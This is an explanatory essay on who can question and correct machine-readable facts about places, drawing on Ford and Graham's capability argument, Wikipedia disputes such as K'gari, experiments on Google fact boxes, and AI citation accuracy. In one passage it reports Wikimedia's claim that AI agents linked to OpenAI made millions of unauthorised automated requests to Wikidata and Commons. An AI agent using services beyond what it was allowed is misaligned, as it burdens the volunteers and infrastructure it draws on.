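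GPTKB, a knowledge base that researchers generated from a language model, has an entry for Jerusalem with 55 statements. In August 2026 the entry listed only Israel under "capitalOf", both Israel and the State of Palestine under "claimedBy", and the State of Palestine under "disputedBy". Anyone who reads the whole entry can see the dispute, but a program that retrieves only "capitalOf" will get "Israel".

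## Power: who can question and change a machine-readable fact

Ford and Graham noticed that people who disliked what Google and Wikidata were doing had trouble explaining why. Wikipedia exists so that others can share its contents, and a search engine that passes its facts on to millions of people seems to serve that purpose. Ford and Graham think the critics struggled because they described the problem as missing information rather than as what people can no longer do.

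They take this idea from Amartya Sen, who judged development programmes by what people could actually do or be as a result. He called these abilities "capabilities" to separate them from rights and resources that people have only on paper. Ford and Graham also cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who counts control over one's environment and effective participation in politics among the basic capabilities. People have long fought over public land and the right to assemble in cities, and Ford and Graham think they should have a similar say in how their city appears online.

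Their argument runs as follows:

1. Being able to check and dispute how others describe your city is a capability.
2. Wikipedia gives people this ability through citations, "citation needed" tags, editing and talk pages.
3. Extraction removes it, because the fact reaches Google, and to a lesser extent Wikidata, without these tools.
4. Control over the description therefore passes to whoever runs the database or search engine.

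The capability matters more for some facts than for others. An outdated population figure is trivial compared with the things Nussbaum had in mind, such as free speech and property, but a disputed capital or a colonial place name is not. The other steps in the argument are claims about how Wikipedia, Wikidata and Google work, and there is evidence on each.

### Who can change a Wikipedia article

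Ford and Graham concede that newcomers struggle with Wikipedia's tools. This weakens their argument more than they acknowledge, because Sen's test applies to Wikipedia too. Most readers never edit, and for someone who doesn't know the rules, an edit button is close to a right they can't use.

Readers can benefit from other people's edits, since a resident who corrects a town's population corrects it for everyone. In a dispute, though, readers benefit only if an editor shares their view of the place and is willing to argue for it.

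Ford's later research suggests that this is often not the case. She leads a three-year study of how Wikipedia represents Australia. Her team examined 35,000 articles about places and interviewed 14 editors. According to UTS's *Does Wikipedia know it all?* (2025), all 14 brought up First Nations place names as a source of controversy, and only 6% of the places had one. Editors spent a year undoing one another's changes to the name of K'gari, which the Queensland government officially renamed from Fraser Island in 2023. Wikipedia's rules on common names and on reliable sources conflicted.

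In *Australia's 'sanitised' history powering AI*, Ford told the news site InnovationAus that many reasonable editors avoid contentious articles about places and don't try to add Indigenous names. As a result, she said, the articles "end up being quite sanitised".

The people who wanted "K'gari" had every tool that Ford and Graham list, as well as a government decision, and still faced a year of conflict. Many residents therefore had little power over Wikipedia's description of their home even before Google copied anything. Wikipedia at least conducts its disputes in public, so Ford's team could study them and count the missing names, whereas nobody outside Google can study its decisions about fact boxes in this way.

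### Google's feedback form

Ford and Graham argue that Google gave people no way to object, and their main evidence is Google's feedback form as it stood in 2016. A "feedback" link at the bottom of the fact box let users click "Wrong?" above a particular item, such as the word "Jerusalem", and describe the error.

Ford and Graham contradict themselves about Google's form for reporting errors. They write that a user can report an error but gets no reply, and soon afterwards that users cannot tell Google whether its facts are accurate. Their screenshots support the first, milder claim.

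Ford and Graham based the stronger claim on Google's help pages, where the company said that feedback "won't directly influence the ranking of any single page" and that it tried out tens of thousands of possible changes to its search engine in a typical year. The first statement is about the ranking of links and the second is about experiments with the whole search engine, so neither shows what Google did when somebody reported a wrong fact. Ford and Graham could have reported the population figure for Oxford and waited to see if it changed, but they describe no such test.

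Ford and Graham's complaint about accountability still holds. Someone who reported an error to Google by clicking "Wrong?" could not see whether anyone had read the report, what evidence Google would accept, or whether others had reported the same error. On Wikipedia, an edit usually appears at once, and if someone reverses it, the article's public history shows who did.

### Is a link to Wikipedia enough?

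Google's fact box often links to the Wikipedia article, so a reader can click through and use Wikipedia's tools to object. Sen's test is about what people can do if they choose, and on this view people who don't click have chosen not to.

McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, measured how fact boxes affect that choice. They recruited 224 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked each to look up seven things on Google. Everyone installed a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group, secretly deleted fact boxes and direct answers that might have come from Wikipedia but left the ordinary links in place.

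| | Boxes visible | Boxes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that led to a Wikipedia visit | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| "I found this on Google" | 52% | 9% |
| "I found this on Wikipedia" | 22% | 34% |

The boxes cut visits to Wikipedia by almost half. They also changed where people thought the information came from, which supports Ford and Graham more strongly because someone who believes that Google is the source has no reason to look for Wikipedia's talk page, even with a link to the article on the screen. But the participants were paid $3.25 and mostly looked up set topics, such as films and celebrities. A resident who finds a mistake about their own city has more reason to trace its source.

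In another experiment by the same researchers, 22 people, most of them students of science, engineering or medicine, used the extension on their own computers for two to three weeks. They knew that it recorded their searches but not that it altered the results. Facts in the boxes almost never had a citation, but Google cited a source for 93% of the direct answers it gave to questions. It was therefore able to show sources when it chose to.

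This experiment also tested how much Google depends on Wikipedia. When Wikipedia links were visible, people clicked on something on 26.1% of the result pages. When the extension removed those links, the figure fell to 14.0%. The sample was small, and the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.065) once the researchers allowed for differences between participants. Wikipedia also depended on Google, since 84.5% of the visits to Wikipedia came through it.

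Ford and Graham describe power moving from users to search engines. These results suggest that Google would also lose something without Wikipedia's editors. That gives Wikipedia as an organisation some bargaining power, but it does not help an individual reader who wants to correct a fact box.

### The volunteers behind Wikidata

In 2023 Ford and Andrew Iliadis examined a database, Wikidata, rather than the search engine. They call Wikidata "semantic infrastructure", meaning data that people have sorted and labelled as facts so that search engines and voice assistants can draw on it.

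The people who maintain this infrastructure are mostly unseen. Ford and Iliadis cite a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues, who divided Wikidata's volunteers into "Architects", who design the properties, and "Masons", who enter and correct the data. The 2016 complaint that Wikidata demands technical skill applies more to the Architects' work than to the Masons'. Anyone who can fill in a web form can correct a city's population, but changing which properties exist or how Wikidata classifies things takes much more knowledge.

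Ford and Iliadis think the more basic choices happen in the classification, where few users look. Near the top, they found categories such as "greatness" and "bad", the latter described as an "item with negative value to the consumer". Editors can add rival values to a statement about a city, but they have to express them in categories somebody else has defined.

Zhang and colleagues also found that Wikidata's editors, unlike Wikipedia's, did not know how others used their work, because it reaches the public through other organisations' software. A volunteer who corrects a fact about Johannesburg can see the change in Wikidata but may never learn whether it reached a voice assistant.

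Ford and Iliadis warn that Wikidata's openness could lead to its downfall. Companies can copy the whole database, merge it with their own data without credit, and eventually stop needing it. If the public also stops visiting, the project loses potential volunteers and donors.

Companies still seem to need the data, because a copy soon goes out of date as cities elect new mayors and hold new censuses. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, said that AI agents it linked to OpenAI had made millions of unauthorised automated requests, mostly to Wikidata and to Wikimedia Commons, its media library. The Foundation thought this traffic might have contributed to a partial failure of Wikidata's query service in May, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). The more immediate danger is that companies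 use the data heavily but do little to support the project.

### Ford on language models

Ford extended the argument to language models in an October 2023 talk at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, "Is the Web Eating Itself?". According to Zuckerman's notes on the talk (*Heather Ford*, 2023), she saw the chatbot as a successor to Google's fact box because both replace a list of pages with a single answer.

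She also stressed that, unlike a knowledge graph, a language model does not store each fact as an entry that somebody can find and change. It produces text by predicting the next words from patterns in its training data. Ford's example was Brian Hood, the mayor of a town near Melbourne. ChatGPT repeatedly described him as having committed financial fraud, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed it. Hood considered suing OpenAI. If the error had been in a Wikipedia article, he could have raised it on the talk page, and everyone could have seen whether editors fixed it.

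In the talk, Ford described verifiability as a set of rights and responsibilities, in which readers have a right to information with meaningful sources and editors have a duty to provide those sources. She based this on the capability argument from 2016.

Ford then studied what Wikipedia's own community thought, in a project with Michael Davis and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu that the Wikimedia Research Fund paid for and that UTS dates from July 2023 to October 2024. Bjork-James (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces her summary of the concerns:

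- AI-generated errors are hard to check.
- Small language editions have too few editors to keep control.
- Companies exploit the editors' work.
- Readers may turn to AI instead of Wikipedia.
- Broken links between claims and sources stop readers from checking facts or helping to curate them.

A colleague who went with Ford to the 2023 Wikimania conference recalled in an article for UTS (2025) that the main worry there was Wikipedia's survival, since people might have no reason to visit it if a chatbot could tell them everything they needed.

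### AI answers with citations

Many AI answers now link to their sources, which meets part of the 2016 complaint. The fact box had one unsourced line for Jerusalem, whereas a chatbot that searches the web can explain that both Israel and Palestine claim the city, link to a source for each claim, and answer a follow-up question about who recognises each claim. This is closer to the "proof" that Berners-Lee and his colleagues imagined in 2001 than the fact box was.

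A link helps only if the linked page supports the sentence. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2023 audit in which Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences generated by commercial AI search engines. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports the same kind of error. Wiki Education, which runs programmes for new Wikipedia editors, ran an AI-text detector on 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022, and it flagged 178. Few of these had invented references. The more serious problem was plausible text citing a real source that did not support it. These were draft encyclopedia articles, so the result does not give an error rate for chatbots. It does show how a citation can mislead readers when a missing one would not, because they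 may trust the link without opening it.

AI can also make checking easier. Bjork-James describes how the Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer asked GPT-5 to look for errors in each day's featured article for a month. It suggested 56 possible errors, and Bayer confirmed 38. Few readers would have had the time or knowledge to find so many without it.

Citations are less useful to someone who wants to object to a chatbot's answer. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so there is no shared text to correct and no public record of earlier complaints. A resident can edit the Wikipedia article that the chatbot cited and hope that the next answer uses the new version. If the error came from the model's training, there may be no page to edit.

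### Traffic and paid agreements

Wikipedia relies on visitors because some of them become editors or donors. McMahon and colleagues discuss the fear of a "death spiral", in which fewer visits lead to fewer edits and donations, and then to worse articles for Google to use.

AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, have revived this fear. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares monthly search traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to their German or French versions. The comparison assumes that traffic to the different versions would have followed similar trends without AI Overviews. The researchers found that traffic to the English articles fell substantially relative to the other versions.

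*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that a University of Washington paper put the loss of search referrals at about 5%, and that Google disputes the metric. That is far less than the near-halving in the 2017 experiment, but it counted only searches where Google had both a Wikipedia link and a box that drew on Wikipedia. A fall in visits may also take years to affect the number of editors. McMahon and colleagues thought the most active editors seldom reach articles through Google, though many may first have discovered Wikipedia that way.

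Some companies now pay for access to Wikipedia's data. In January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, alongside Google and several smaller companies. Wikipedia's licence and Wikidata's CC0 dedication already let anyone reuse the contents, so these companies are paying for faster access and larger volumes than they could get by copying web pages.

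Brent Hecht, who worked on the 2017 experiments, has argued that Wikimedia should use its power to withhold content in negotiations with AI companies. Wikimedia can slow down or block their software, but it cannot take back the copies they already have, which limits how hard it can bargain. Open Future, a think tank, warns that Wikimedia could become a "dark commons", which everyone uses but nobody sees and which has no influence over the systems it feeds.

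Wikimedia Enterprise's agreements with its customers would be an obvious place to require companies to show where facts came from. In her 2023 talk, Ford complained that the service gave customers too little guidance on citation. Payment alone may help Wikipedia survive, but it gives a resident of Jerusalem no more say over a chatbot's answers about the city.

### Would keeping the sources solve the problem?

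Ford and Graham propose that people who build these databases keep provenance with the data, so that users can at least trace a statement to its origin. They point to WikiCite, a project to improve sourcing on Wikidata, as a start. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, had already published a standard for recording provenance in 2013, but companies had no reason to use it.

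Showing a fact's source and date would work well as a remedy for simple errors. If Oxford's population had appeared with both, readers would have known whom to contact if the figure was wrong.

The remedy would do much less in a dispute, because Google would still choose which claim about Jerusalem to display. Ford and Graham overstate their case when they attribute search engines' growing control to the loss of provenance. Google's control comes mainly from its many users and the prominence of the fact box, and it would keep both even if it cited every fact perfectly.

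McMahon and colleagues suggest putting edit buttons in Google's fact boxes. Users could then send a correction to Wikipedia, where others could see and discuss it. Google would still decide when to update its copy.

In 2023, Ford proposed a "campaign for verifiability". She wanted AI systems to flag claims that users cannot verify, and open licences to signal that public knowledge should stay verifiable. But as Vrandečić noted about Wikidata, copyright does not cover individual facts, so a licence can do little to make companies name their sources.

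None of these proposals would require a company to answer a complaint. If Google published the errors people report, with its decision and reasons for each, those people would have something much closer to a Wikipedia talk page.
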